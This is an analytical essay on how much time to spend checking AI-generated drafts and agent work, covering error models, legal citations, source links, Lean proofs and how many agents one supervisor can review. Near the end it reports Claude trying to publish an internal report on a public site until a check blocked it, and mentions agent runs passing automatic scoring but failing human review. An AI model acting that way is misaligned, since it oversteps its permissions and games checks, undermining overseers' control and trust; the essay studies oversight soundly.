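Suppose first that people make no errors when they write by hand, so *h* is zero. The medical writers who edited ChatGPT drafts saved 50 minutes per summary. The study didn't measure how many errors the drafts had or what share the writers caught. If each draft had one error and the writers caught half of them, an average of 0.5 errors per summary would remain, and the drafts would be worth using only if a missed error did less harm than losing 100 minutes. The better of the two ambient scribes at UCLA saved 23 seconds a note. If one note in ten still had an error after checking, the scribe would be worth using only if that error did less harm than losing 230 seconds. A misspelled street name might do less harm than that, but a wrong dose would almost certainly do more.

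Of course, people do make errors when they write by hand. Rearranging the inequality shows that a draft that saves time pays if

*L* < time saved / (*n*(1 − *d*) − *h*).

If the medical writers' own summaries averaged 0.25 errors each, the limit on *L* would rise from 100 minutes to 200. If one handwritten note in 20 had an error, the limit for the scribe would rise from 230 seconds to 460. Once *h* is as high as the number of errors left in a checked draft, *L* has no limit, and any time saved is worthwhile. Some scribes could easily meet this condition, since the emergency physicians in Seoul, when writing by hand, often omitted the same items as the AI. But AI notes seem to omit less and invent more than human ones, so a fair comparison needs a separate *L* for each kind of error.

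Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, give figures for one clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases with and without AI. With AI, the average time per case fell from 173 seconds to 117, but the share of cases in which the clinician agreed with experts on all 14 possible findings fell from 44.7% to 39.5%. AI therefore saved about 18 minutes for each additional wrong reading, so using it was worthwhile only if avoiding a wrong reading was worth less than 18 minutes of the clinician's time. The drop in accuracy is two cases, which could be chance, and Huang and colleagues use the data only to show how to fit their model.

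### How long to check

The detection rate rises the longer a checker looks. Suppose a checker finds the remaining errors at a constant rate *k* per minute, so that a draft that started with *n* errors still has *n* × e^(−*kt*) after *t* minutes. If *k* is 0.1, the checker finds about half of the errors in the first seven minutes, half of the rest in the next seven, and so on.

The checking time plus the loss from residual errors is

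*t* + *L* × *n* × e^(−*kt*).

Another minute of checking costs one minute and prevents a loss of about *k* × *L* × (errors remaining). The checker should continue as long as that loss is more than a minute, and stop when

errors remaining = 1 / (*kL*).

Setting the derivative of the total cost to zero gives the same answer, and solving for the time gives *t* = ln(*knL*) / *k*. If *knL* is 1 or less, checking isn't worth any time.

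With *k* at 0.1 and *L* at 200, the checker should stop when an average of 0.05 errors remain per draft, or one error in every 20 drafts.

| Errors in the draft | Best checking time (minutes) | Errors left | Checking time plus loss (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 0.05 | 47 |
| 1 | 30 | 0.05 | 40 |
| 0.1 | 7 | 0.05 | 17 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | 2 |

When the number of errors per draft falls from 1 to 0.05, readers see no improvement, because the whole benefit goes to the checker, who spends less time checking. Better drafts reduce errors in the final text only once drafts average fewer than 0.05 errors.

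Counting missed errors changes the result for the researcher's abstract. Writing it by hand took 60 minutes, while the AI draft took 15 minutes to check and 10 to correct. If the draft has one error, a 15-minute check leaves an average of 0.22 errors, which add 45 minutes. The total is then 70 minutes, so the researcher should have written the abstract by hand. A 30-minute check lowers the total to 50 minutes, so using the draft saves 10 minutes.

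These values of *k* and *L* are only illustrations, since nobody has measured either for authors checking abstracts. If *L* were 2,000 minutes, the best check would be 23 minutes longer for any draft already worth checking, and even a draft with 0.05 errors would be worth checking for 23 minutes. The model also assumes that checkers introduce no errors and that correcting time is fixed.

Statisticians worked out rules like this for proofreading decades ago. *Collective Proofreading and the Optimal Voting Rule* (Kim, Lee and Shin, 2022) gives an example in which a text has five errors on average, each reading finds half of those that remain, and a missed error costs ten times as much as a reading. It is best to read that text five times, which leaves about 0.16 errors on average.

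Ferguson and Hardwick (1989), in *Stopping rules for proofreading*, show that a proofreader should fix the number of readings in advance if the number of errors follows a Poisson distribution, as it would if errors occurred independently at a steady rate. Someone who has found ten errors should then stop at the same point as someone who has found none. This works only if the proofreader already knows how many errors such texts usually have. An author trying out a new model doesn't know that, and should take several early errors as a sign that the draft is bad.

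### When some errors are harder to find

The assumption of a constant *k* is probably too optimistic. Tierney (1983), in *The Hazards of Optimal Proofreading*, pointed out that "adn" is easier to spot than a misspelling in a German journal title, and that both are easier than a wrong cross-reference to an equation. The easy errors disappear first, so those that remain are harder to find than the average suggests. In one of Tierney's examples, a reader finds 90% of errors per reading on average. After four readings of a text with 100 errors, the simple model predicts that 0.01 will remain, but the true figure is 0.22, or 22 times as many. (Tierney says that the detection rates in this example have a standard deviation of 0.05, but the published parameters imply about 0.10. With 0.05, the factor would be about 3.)

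Suppose half of the errors in AI abstracts are easy, with a *k* of 0.18, and half are hard, with a *k* of 0.02. The average is still 0.1, but a 30-minute check of a draft with one error now leaves 0.28 errors instead of 0.05. Checking for longer barely helps, since the best stopping point is now 36 minutes, which still leaves 0.24 errors. At 200 minutes per missed error, these would add 49 minutes, and the researcher would do better to write the abstract by hand if *h* is low. The split is invented, but the experts who checked story summaries did much worse on hard errors than on easy ones.

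When errors are rare, the checker may also find a smaller share of them per minute. Suppose that *k* falls from 0.1 to 0.05 as drafts improve from one error to 0.1. The stopping point is now 0.1, so the checker should sign the better draft without checking it, and readers get twice as many errors as before. The total cost still falls from 40 minutes to 20, but only the checker benefits.

### Does the duty to verify cancel the gain?

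Yuvaraj (2025) argues in *The Verification-Value Paradox* that AI's net value to lawyers is often negligible, because any gain in efficiency brings "a correspondingly greater imperative to manually verify" the output. Lawyers have strict duties of honesty to the court, and Yuvaraj thinks AI can't meet that standard unaided because it has no connection to reality and its workings are opaque. In a newspaper commentary, *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI* (2025), Yuvaraj calls the paradox a hypothesis and says that lawyers must verify AI output "exhaustively".

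Above the Law's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii* gives the example of an AI model that does ten hours' worth of a lawyer's legal research and produces 25 citations. The lawyer then has to confirm that each case exists and supports the claim, which could take eight hours or more by the article's guess, or about 19 minutes per citation. Checking 25 citations at the rates of the teams who wrote review articles with ChatGPT would take one to three hours if people had collected the references, and 5 to 12.5 hours if ChatGPT had supplied them. The paradox is therefore plausible when the AI finds its own sources, and much less so when the lawyer already has them, as an author checking an abstract does.

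The model gives little support to the general claim. The best checking time depends on the number of errors, the speed of checking and the stakes, but not on how long the text would have taken to write. Higher stakes call for more checking, but if *k* is 0.1, each tenfold increase in *L* adds only 23 minutes. A long brief takes longer to check than an abstract, but it also takes longer to write.

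Slaw's *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a critique by a practitioner, objects that lawyers already verify junior colleagues' memos and experts' reports, and that Yuvaraj has no data on whether AI work takes longer to verify. In the model, the net time saved depends on that difference in checking time. Suppose that the researcher's handwritten abstract has 0.1 errors and the AI draft has one, and that the researcher checks either text at the same *k* until only 0.05 errors remain. The loss from residual errors is then the same for both, so the stakes don't affect the comparison. The AI draft needs 23 more minutes of checking but saves 50 minutes of writing and correcting, a net saving of 27 minutes.

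A reader replying below the critique makes the best argument for the paradox. It can take a long time to confirm that an invented case doesn't exist, whereas a lawyer who finds cases by ordinary research has found and read real ones. If so, *k* is lower for AI text than for the lawyer's own, and high stakes do count against using AI.

Missing cases are even worse. In *From Process to Evidence*, an analysis of New York's court rules on AI, Williams (2026) argues that the only way to find a missing authority is to redo the work. For such errors, *k* is close to zero and checking takes about as long as the research itself. The problem is smaller for summaries, because the checker has to search only one source.

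Williams notes that under the American Bar Association's guidance, how much a lawyer should verify depends on the tool and the task, which is close to the stopping rule. To follow it, a lawyer needs to know how often a tool makes each kind of error and how likely a reviewer is to catch it. Williams finds that nobody has collected that evidence for legal work.

Experiments have found gains on some tasks, but not all. When a defendant in a debt case doesn't respond, the court has to check the creditor's documents before ruling against them. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, had 66 law students do this review with or without AI recommendations that cited passages in the documents. Students with AI were 25.9% faster on the average requirement and 6.0% more accurate. Because they saved time and made fewer errors, using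 the AI was worthwhile no matter how serious an error is.

Human reviewers in a real court also make many mistakes. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases that a Los Angeles court had approved, at an average of about four minutes each. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented a judgment altogether, and 32% had errors that needed correcting first. But the reviewers' task is itself checking documents, so these results don't show what happens when AI writes a brief. In an earlier experiment they describe, AI summaries of legal complaints didn't make law students faster or better.

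*AI-Powered Lawyering*, a randomised trial by Schwarcz and colleagues, used tasks closer to ordinary legal work. According to AI World (2026), law students with AI were 38% to 140% more productive on five of six tasks. Those whose tool drew on legal sources produced about as many hallucinations as students without AI, while those who used the reasoning model o1-preview produced more. The students weren't filing anything in court, so they had less reason than a practising lawyer to check every citation. Still, these results are evidence against the claim that verification cancels the gain in most legal work.

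### Who pays for a missed error

So far the checker has counted the whole loss from a missed error, but other people usually bear much of it. If a wrong figure wastes two minutes for each of 100 readers, the author loses nothing unless somebody notices. A checker who considers only their own loss will stop too early. The table shows this for a draft with one error, where missing it loses 200 minutes in total.

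| Checker's own loss per error (minutes) | Checking time (minutes) | Errors left | Checking time plus everyone's loss (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 30 | 0.05 | 40 |
| 50 | 16 | 0.2 | 56 |
| 20 | 7 | 0.5 | 107 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 200 |

A researcher who personally loses 50 minutes per error would be happy with the draft. It takes 36 minutes of that researcher's time, including 10 minutes of correcting, instead of the 60 needed to write the abstract. But it takes 66 minutes of everyone's time combined, so as a group they would be better off if the researcher had written it by hand.

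Huang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for employees, who usually lose less from a failure than their employer does. In their model, nobody is lazy or mistaken about the AI. Each person does the task by hand, has the AI do it and checks the result, or has the AI do it and doesn't check. A small difference in checking skill can change which option someone chooses. A more capable AI can leave the employer worse off, because people who are bad at checking may stop doing the task themselves.

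For the same reason, co-authors can disagree about how long to check. Someone who would lose ten times as much from an error as a colleague would should want to check for 23 minutes longer. Kim and colleagues show that a majority vote on when to stop proofreading can lead to too little or too much checking.

When a lawyer files an unchecked draft in court, much of the resulting work falls to other people. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. In each, someone has to check the citations, the opposing side may have to look for errors too, and the court may have to hold a hearing. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) describes *Noland v. Land of the Free*, in which a California appeals court refused to make the side that had filed invented citations pay its opponents, partly because the opponents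 hadn't alerted the court to them.

Telling people to check doesn't change what they lose by not checking. Williams describes a law firm whose written policy required independent verification of AI output. One of its lawyers still filed documents containing hallucinations.

Penalties can shift the loss from missed errors back to the checker. *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (2026) proves that an employee will check as much as is best for everyone if the expected penalty for a defect equals the damage it does to others. If only one error in ten comes to light, the penalty has to be ten times the damage. For an error that wastes 200 minutes of readers' time, the penalty would be more than 33 hours of the author's time, which no journal is likely to demand. Reputation can also encourage checking. In the model from *Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (2025), people who care more about the future put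 more effort into verification.

An employer could instead pay a bonus for each error found, but this gets expensive as drafts improve. With *k* at 0.1, the first minute of checking finds about 0.1 errors in a draft with one error, so a bonus worth ten minutes' pay is enough to get someone to start checking. If only one draft in 100 has an error, the bonus has to be worth 1,000 minutes' pay. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes a related result by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who call it the human-AI contracting paradox. As AI errors become rarer, motivating people to keep checking costs more, and an organisation may rationally choose a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged.

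## What makes checking cheaper without making it weaker?

Paying people to check for longer gets expensive, so it would be better to help them find more errors in the same time. The most promising way is probably to show them the source passages behind each statement. In one experiment, this cut the time per judgement by 28%, and people caught at least as many errors. Some other aids save time by making people less careful. In the same experiment, showing people an AI's explanation of why an answer was right cut the time by 45%, but the share of errors they caught fell from about 74% to 40%. Any test of a method therefore has to measure how many errors people catch as well as how long they take.

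### Links to the source

*Traceable Text* (Kambhamettu, Flores and Head, 2024) describes a tool that helps patients read their medical notes. GPT-4 summarises the note in plain language, splits the summary into small claims, and looks for the passage in the note that matches each claim. When the reader points at a claim, the tool highlights the matching passage. An invented claim either has no link or links to a passage that may contradict it.

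GPT-4 looks for the linked passages after it has written the summary, so the links don't record how it wrote the summary, and it can pick the wrong passages. Medical experts judged 129 of 159 links completely correct, 18 slightly off in meaning and 12 wrong, mostly where the summary itself was wrong.

Twenty people then answered questions about notes whose summaries contained real GPT-4 errors. With links, they got 70% of the questions right and took 1.8 minutes on average, compared with 12.5% and 2.9 minutes without links. Yet they were about as confident in their answers without links as with them.

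The improvement is large, but each percentage comes from only 40 answers. The 12.5% isn't a detection rate, because people had to tick every correct option out of five to get a question right. Each question also concerned a point on which the summary and the note disagreed, so people knew where to look, whereas the researcher with the abstract has to work out which sentence is wrong.

Two other experiments had people judge whether AI answers were correct, which is closer to checking a draft. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) showed 162 members of the American public facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from three news articles about threatened animals. The researchers had made 30% of them wrong. One group could open the whole article, another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the words of the answer, and a third saw an AI's explanation. In *HoT*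 (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025), 63 students judged AI answers to arithmetic and reading questions. Half the answers were wrong. Some students saw coloured highlights connecting facts in the answer to the same facts in the question.

| Task and aid | Seconds per judgement | Errors caught | Correct answers rejected | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News facts, whole article | 46 | 74% | 9% | 2.0 |
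| News facts, matching paragraphs | 33 | 81% | 16% | 1.9 |
| News facts, AI explanation | 25 | 40% | 2% | 1.8 |
| Question answers, no highlights | 62 | 72% | 21% | 1.4 |
| Question answers, highlights | 47 | 55% | 16% | 1.1 |

The percentages for news facts are estimates based on published figures for people's overall accuracy and the share of answers they accepted. If exactly 30% of the answers were wrong, the detection rate is (accuracy − acceptance + 0.3) / 0.6. For the whole article, that is (0.857 − 0.715 + 0.3) / 0.6, or about 74%. Sensitivity means the same as in signal detection theory, and its values here are rough because they come from group averages.

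The matching paragraphs saved time with little or no loss of sensitivity. They also made people more willing to object, perhaps because three paragraphs didn't always contain enough to confirm an answer. An author with the paper open can tolerate a few extra false alarms.

The highlights saved nearly as much time, but students caught far fewer errors, probably because an answer can take every fact from the question and still add them up wrongly. The students could see that the facts matched, and some may have trusted the reasoning too. In the medical notes, by contrast, the linked passage often contradicted the claim directly, so following the link exposed the error.

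Nguyen and colleagues estimate that highlights would improve people's overall accuracy in practice, because highlights help when more than about 75% of the AI's answers are correct, and AI answers are usually right. But overall accuracy is the wrong target for an abstract, where a missed error usually does more harm than a needless query.

Links seem well suited to statements such as "we took 51 measurements" and less suited to conclusions. Irons and colleagues found that the type of aid made no detectable difference to accuracy on short facts, such as where a study took place. On lists and summaries, people with the whole article did significantly better than those with an AI explanation. They also scored higher than those with matching paragraphs, but that difference could be due to chance.

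These results apply to people who use the links. Irons and colleagues excluded responses from participants who rarely opened the supporting information. A busy author might see that every sentence has a link, feel reassured and never click one.

Checking that the links are right can also take more time than the links save. The experts who validated summaries and links for Kambhamettu and colleagues usually took 10 to 25 minutes for a summary of about 150 words and a note of about 300, which together take two minutes to read.

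Links don't reveal omissions, because a missing statement has nothing to click on. The tool for medical notes partly addresses this by letting the reader hold down a key to highlight every passage in the note that the summary covers, then look through the rest for anything important. That is practical for a 300-word note, but an abstract leaves out nearly everything in its paper, so most of the paper would stay unhighlighted and the author would still have to decide what was missing.

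### Checking claim by claim

Someone who approves a whole sentence at once can easily miss one wrong detail. A claim-by-claim check splits a sentence such as "The drug reduced relapses by 30% in 212 adults over one year" into separate claims about the direction of the effect, its size, the number of people, who they were and how long the trial lasted. The checker has to give a verdict on each one.

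Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) used this method in *FABLES* on AI summaries of 26 recent fiction books. They had GPT-4 split the summaries into claims, with instructions to make each claim understandable on its own and to keep its time, place and cause where possible. They checked 100 of the claims against the summaries, and all matched. They then hired people who had already read the books to mark each claim as faithful, unfaithful, partly supported or impossible to verify, and to give reasons and quotations.

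Each reader took about 11 hours to check five summaries and earned $200, or just over two hours and $40 per summary. A summary had about 24 claims, so each claim took more than five minutes to check on average, even though the readers knew the book.

The readers probably spent much of that time documenting their verdicts. One could tell "right away" whether an abstract claim was true, but had trouble finding a quotation to prove it. An author who only has to reach a verdict could work much faster. But looking for evidence is also how an author catches a false memory, so skipping it weakens the check.

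The experiment didn't compare this method with ordinary reading, so it's uncertain how much it improves error detection. The fiction writers who rechecked summaries of their own stories found errors even in some they had rated fully faithful. That suggests the method helps, though any second reading might have caught some of those errors.

Splitting a summary into claims doesn't make every claim easy to check. About half of the unfaithful claims in *FABLES* took indirect reasoning to reject. One summary claimed that a character's meeting with another writer triggered admiration. The reader rejected this because nothing in the book showed any admiration, which no single passage could have established.

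Readers noted omissions and the models' tendency to give too much space to the end of a book only when they commented on a summary as a whole. A checker who goes claim by claim therefore still needs to read the whole summary once and ask what is missing.

### A second model that looks for errors

A second model can read the summary and its source and flag statements that look wrong. In *STORYSUMM*, such flags helped people catch more of the hard errors, but people also rejected more summaries that others had judged faithful.

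The AI explanations in the experiment by Irons and colleagues show how badly a second model can mislead people, but they weren't a fair test of error-flagging. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer, but told the model to justify every answer, right or wrong. It sometimes objected anyway. A model told to look for faults would presumably do less harm.

Sensitivity barely fell when people saw the explanations, which suggests that they mainly became more reluctant to object. If so, warning them to be suspicious might restore much of the detection rate. But they may instead have followed the explanation, rejecting an answer when the AI criticised it and accepting it otherwise. In that case, a warning would help only if it got them to look for evidence themselves.

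Flags also tempt authors to check only what the model has flagged. Suppose that 100 abstracts contain 1,000 statements, 50 of them wrong, and a model flags 80% of the errors and 10% of the correct statements. It flags 135 statements, 40 of which are wrong. Authors who check everything and catch 70% of the errors find 35. If they check only the flagged statements and catch 70% of the errors there, they find 28, but they have about a seventh as many statements to check.

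People who check only the flagged statements might catch a larger share of the errors in them, because errors make up 30% of those statements, compared with 5% of all statements, and people tend to miss fewer errors when errors are common. If they caught 90% of the flagged errors, they would find 36, no fewer than if they checked every statement.

Authors who check only flagged statements can find at most 40 of the 50 errors, because nobody looks at the ten the second model missed. If that model tends to miss the same errors as the one that wrote the draft, it may flag far fewer than 80%. At 40%, even authors who caught every flagged error would find only 20. Nobody seems to have tested how people's detection changes when they check only flagged statements. Until someone does, it would be safer to check flagged statements most closely but still check the rest.

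False alarms can be rare when the question is simple, such as whether a reference exists. *AI-Powered Citation Auditing* (2025) describes an AI system that verified 91.7% of the references it checked in published papers, with fewer than 0.5% false positives. Statements in a summary are harder to judge because they can be partly right. The readers in *FABLES* marked between 7% and 17% of each model's claims as only partly supported.

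AI checkers did poorly on those books. The best one, Claude 3 Opus given the whole book, scored 58 out of 100 on a measure that combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that are correct. Models have improved a lot since early 2024, but even the best AI judge in *Averaging Bias* disagreed with a human checker on many sentences.

A thorough automatic check can cost far more than the draft. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *VEX-Bench*, had seven models write news-style articles, then checked them with a fact-checking agent, a version of Claude with web search. On average, an article cost 1.45 US cents to generate and 17.86 cents to check, about 12 times as much. Checking cost 147 and 169 times as much as writing for the two cheapest models, and 3.6 times as much for the most expensive.

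The ratios vary mainly because the cost of writing varies. Checking cost between 15 and 22 cents whichever model wrote the article, so a cheaper writing model makes the ratio look worse without making the check more expensive.

The articles were also deliberately misleading, and some cited real institutions for invented claims, so the agent had to search for evidence. Web searches made up nearly two-thirds of its costs. A model checking an abstract against its paper could skip them because it already has the source. Even 18 cents buys only about 12 seconds of an expert's time at the wages in GDPval, so an AI check of a single abstract is worth buying if it saves the author more time than that without lowering detection. The ratio matters more to a platform that has to screen millions of cheap texts.

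### Checklists and first drafts

A checklist can include items specifically about omissions. In *Simple Checklists to Verify the Accuracy of AI-Generated Research Summaries*, Veletsianos (2025) proposes that authors fill in a checklist and publish it with any AI-made audio or video summary of their paper. One version is for academic audiences and another is for the general public. The items are meant to confirm that the summary represents the research accurately and includes its important details and limitations.

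This is an editorial proposal, and Veletsianos invites others to refine it. There don't seem to be any figures yet for how long the checklists take or how many errors they catch. A question such as "Does the summary state the main limitation?" may prompt the author to think of something the summary left out. Publishing the answers also puts the author's reputation at stake, which may encourage a longer check. But an author can tick a box in a second without checking, so anyone testing the checklists would need to plant errors and omissions in the summaries as well as time the authors.

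Writing one's own version before seeing the AI's should help with omissions too, because the author has to recall what matters without the draft's influence. But it gives up the time saved on writing. In the study by Doss and colleagues, the hand surgeon took 68% longer to write a note and then edit the AI's than to just write the note.

A related experiment, published in *Scientific Reports* in 2026, looked at how different uses of AI affect the writer. According to Penn State's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds*, about 270 professionals did a writing task either by hand, by using AI to develop their own ideas, or by copying and pasting its text. Everyone then did a second task without AI.

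Participants reported how confident they were in their own ability, how meaningful the work felt, how much the text felt like theirs, and how much they enjoyed the task and liked the result. Copying reduced the sense of ownership by nearly 20%, and confidence and meaning by nearly 10%, compared with writing by hand. People who worked on their own ideas with AI gave about the same answers as those who wrote by hand.

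At first, copying increased enjoyment and satisfaction by as much as 29%. But on the second task, those who had copied were 21% less satisfied with their work than those who had written by hand both times.

The experiment did not measure checking time or the number of errors caught. It also compared ways of using AI and did not test what happens when people write a full draft first. People who feel that a text is theirs may check it more carefully, but testing that needs a separate experiment.

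Before opening the AI's draft, an author who doesn't want to write the whole abstract could spend two minutes listing the points it must contain. This would give the author a list to check the draft against and still keep most of the time saved by using AI.

### When a computer checks the proof

In mathematics, software can do part of the checking with almost no human effort. An author or an AI model can write a theorem and its proof in the language of Lean, a program that accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. A human referee may need months to check a long proof and can still miss a gap. Lean applies the same standard to every step, however long the proof is and however rare errors are.

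On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an internal model, claiming progress on 372 mathematical problems. About 45% came with code that a proof checker could verify, according to the Xena Project, a blog about computer-checked mathematics. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026).

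Lean would catch a sign error in the middle of a proof, because the next step would no longer follow, but it might not catch one in the theorem itself. The Lean reference manual distinguishes between whether a theorem has a valid proof and what the theorem means. Suppose someone wants to prove that there is no largest prime number, but the formal statement leaves out "prime". Lean will accept a correct proof that there is no largest number, which is true but doesn't show that there is no largest prime.

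People also have to make sure Lean has checked what they think it has. According to the Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, the code must compile without errors, the file containing the main theorem must be among those compiled, and the proof must use only Lean's standard axioms. An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof, so an author could "prove" anything by adding it as an axiom. The manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as code that deliberately tries to mislead, so they require stricter precautions than an honest person's mistakes do.

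The human checker only has to read the formal statement and the definitions it depends on, instead of following the whole proof. Reading these can still take an expert, but a longer proof doesn't necessarily make it harder.

Most claims in an abstract have no such formal version. Lean can't check whether a drug is "an effective and safe treatment option" or whether a summary has left out the main limitation. Even when a paper's proof is machine-checked, its abstract is in ordinary English and can overstate the theorem, so someone who understands both has to compare them.

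## What does this mean for people who supervise AI agents?

People who supervise AI agents have a harder job than authors who check summaries of their own papers, because they didn't do the work they are checking. How many agents one person can supervise depends on how long each review takes. If a review takes a tenth as long as doing the task by hand, one person can keep up with ten agents that work at human speed, but only one that works ten times as fast. Supervisors who fall behind may approve work they haven't examined, so checking the riskiest steps properly is probably better than glancing at all of them.

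### Checking work one didn't do

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. Suppose the researcher with the abstract asks an agent to reanalyse a dataset. The agent takes a hundred steps over several hours, then writes a one-page report.

An agent's report summarizes the agent's work, so a supervisor who reads it isn't checking a summary of their own work. The supervisor knows what the task was, but can't remember whether the agent dropped 14 outliers or which version of the data it used. In Subbiah and colleagues' study of fiction, researchers who first had to read a story took far longer to rate its summaries than the writer did. A supervisor is in the same position as those researchers, but has to read a log of commands instead of a story.

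The researcher has to judge the agent's work as well as compare its report with the log, because an agent may accurately report that it dropped 14 outliers when it should have kept them. One bad step can also spoil everything that follows. If each of 100 steps independently has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only 37%. This is a pessimistic illustration, because agents correct some of their own mistakes.

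An abstract does no harm until somebody publishes it, but an agent can do harm while it is still working. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case inside the company in which the model Claude, after failing to upload a report to an internal drive, tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. An automatic check blocked the attempt. Without that check, a supervisor could have deleted the page, but people might already have read it. A person or a program has to check such a step before the agent takes it, and the agent has to wait in the meantime.

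### Is checking easier than producing?

The AI researcher Jason Wei argues in his 2025 blog post *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law* that some tasks are much easier to verify than to solve. A Sudoku puzzle, for example, takes a long time to solve, but a correct solution takes moments to check. In agent work, the best examples are code with good tests and mathematics with machine-checked proofs. Many people expect supervision to take little effort because they think checking is easier than producing in general, but Wei's claim covers only some tasks.

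NOTA6 (2026), in *凡是容易验证的事情,都会被AI做掉*, a Chinese commentary on Wei's post, lists Wei's five conditions for easy checking: the task has an objective answer, a check takes seconds, one can check many answers at once, the result closely tracks true quality, and the check can rank answers instead of only passing or failing them. People can sometimes create these conditions in advance, for instance by writing test cases before the code. Wei also gives examples of work that is harder to check, such as an essay that takes longer to fact-check than to write.

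Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. If so, agents should be best at the work that is easiest to supervise. There is some evidence for this. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers. By contrast, when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

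In 2022 the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth objected that people generally believe checking is easier than solving because they consider a biased selection of problems. Computer scientists call problems whose solutions are easy to check NP problems, and most of them think that some of these are hard to solve. But that would make checking easier than solving only among problems that are easy to check, which is a much weaker claim. Wentworth's counterexample is a computer program that eventually stops running. Writing one is easy, but no method can determine for every possible program whether it will stop.

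One reply to Wentworth was that a supervisor can reject any program that isn't obviously right and ask for another attempt. This fails when the work looks obviously right but isn't. Another person or model may find the flaw, and the supervisor can usually confirm it quickly once it has been pointed out. Confirming that no flaws are left is much harder, because the supervisor has to rule out every way the work could fail.

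Wei's best cases therefore resemble agent work with a clear target, such as making a program faster or fixing a bug that a test reproduces. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes software engineers who rely on evidence such as passing tests and screenshots instead of following each step. Wentworth's objection applies when something must never happen, such as a change opening a security hole or a clean-up deleting data that someone needs. The choice of a research direction is hard to check for a different reason, since the result may take years to arrive.

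A single task can have both kinds of requirement, because a test can show that a program gives the right output without showing that the agent got there legitimately. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that on METR's tasks of more than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that automatic scoring had counted as successes, so a supervisor who looked only at the score would have accepted runs that failed review.

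### How many agents can one person review?

If a supervisor does nothing but review, the number of agents they can keep up with is

agents per supervisor = time between reviews / time per review.

METR's evaluations give an idea of how much work an agent can now do between reviews. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve relating that time to an AI model's chance of success (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that public models succeed half the time on tasks that take skilled humans up to 27 hours.

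The table assumes that an agent works on one 27-hour task at a time and that the supervisor reviews each task once, at the end. "Ten times human speed" means the agent finishes in 2.7 hours.

| Review time as a share of task length | Time per review | Agents at human speed | Agents at ten times human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16 minutes | 100 | 10 |
| 5% | 1 hour 21 minutes | 20 | 2 |
| 10% | 2 hours 42 minutes | 10 | 1 |
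| 25% | 6 hours 45 minutes | 4 | 0.4 |

Longer tasks don't let a supervisor run more agents unless review takes a smaller share of the time a human would need to do the task. This helps because estimates of task length are uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human times could change METR's horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The agents' speed greatly affects how many of them a supervisor can run, but not how much work gets reviewed. If the share is 10%, each hour of review covers ten hours' worth of human work, whether it comes from ten slow agents or one fast one.

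A review that takes 25% as long as doing the work by hand is close to what people have needed without special aids, and the figure in GDPval was 27%. At 1%, the supervisor has 16 minutes to review work that would take a skilled person more than three days. In that time, they could read about 3,900 words, which might cover the agent's report and some test results but not the work itself. Reviews this short make sense only if tests or other software have done most of the checking.

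Redoing failed tasks often takes more time than reviewing. For example, if each review takes 10% as long as doing the task by hand, and the supervisor redoes the half of the tasks that fail, the average task takes 10% + 50% = 60% as long as working alone. That makes the supervisor 1.7 times as fast. Even if reviews took no time, the supervisor would be only twice as fast.

Shorter tasks would help because agents fail at them less often. Metavert reports that in METR's data from early 2026, the best public models succeeded 50% of the time on tasks of about 12 hours and 80% of the time on tasks of about 1.5 hours. If the same ratio holds for newer models, one that completes 27-hour tasks half the time would complete 3.4-hour tasks 80% of the time. If review still takes 10% as long as doing the task by hand, the average task would take 30% as long, and the supervisor would be 3.3 times as fast.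 But someone has to divide the project into pieces and write instructions for each, and mistakes can arise where the pieces meet.

These are upper limits for a real working day. Agents don't finish at regular intervals, so a supervisor with no spare time will often leave some of them waiting. Switching between ten projects also takes effort, and people monitor a machine less well when other tasks compete for their attention.

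### How often do users approve?

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, long asked users by default to approve actions such as running a command. Anthropic reports that users approved 97% of these requests. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* gives an earlier figure of 93%. Anthropic published the 97% figure when it announced that an automatic check would replace most of these requests by default, so it had a reason to present manual approval as ineffective.

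A supervisor can approve nearly every request and still be paying attention. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 30 of them dangerous. A careful supervisor refuses 27 of the dangerous requests and three harmless ones. A careless supervisor refuses three dangerous requests and 27 harmless ones. Both approve 97% of requests, but the careful supervisor catches 90% of the dangerous ones and the careless supervisor catches 10%. If only one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect supervisor would approve 99.9%.

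Claude Code users are also quite willing to object in other situations, and rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented before starting work. Plans involve choices on which people can reasonably differ, while most commands are routine, so even someone who read both with equal care would probably reject more plans.

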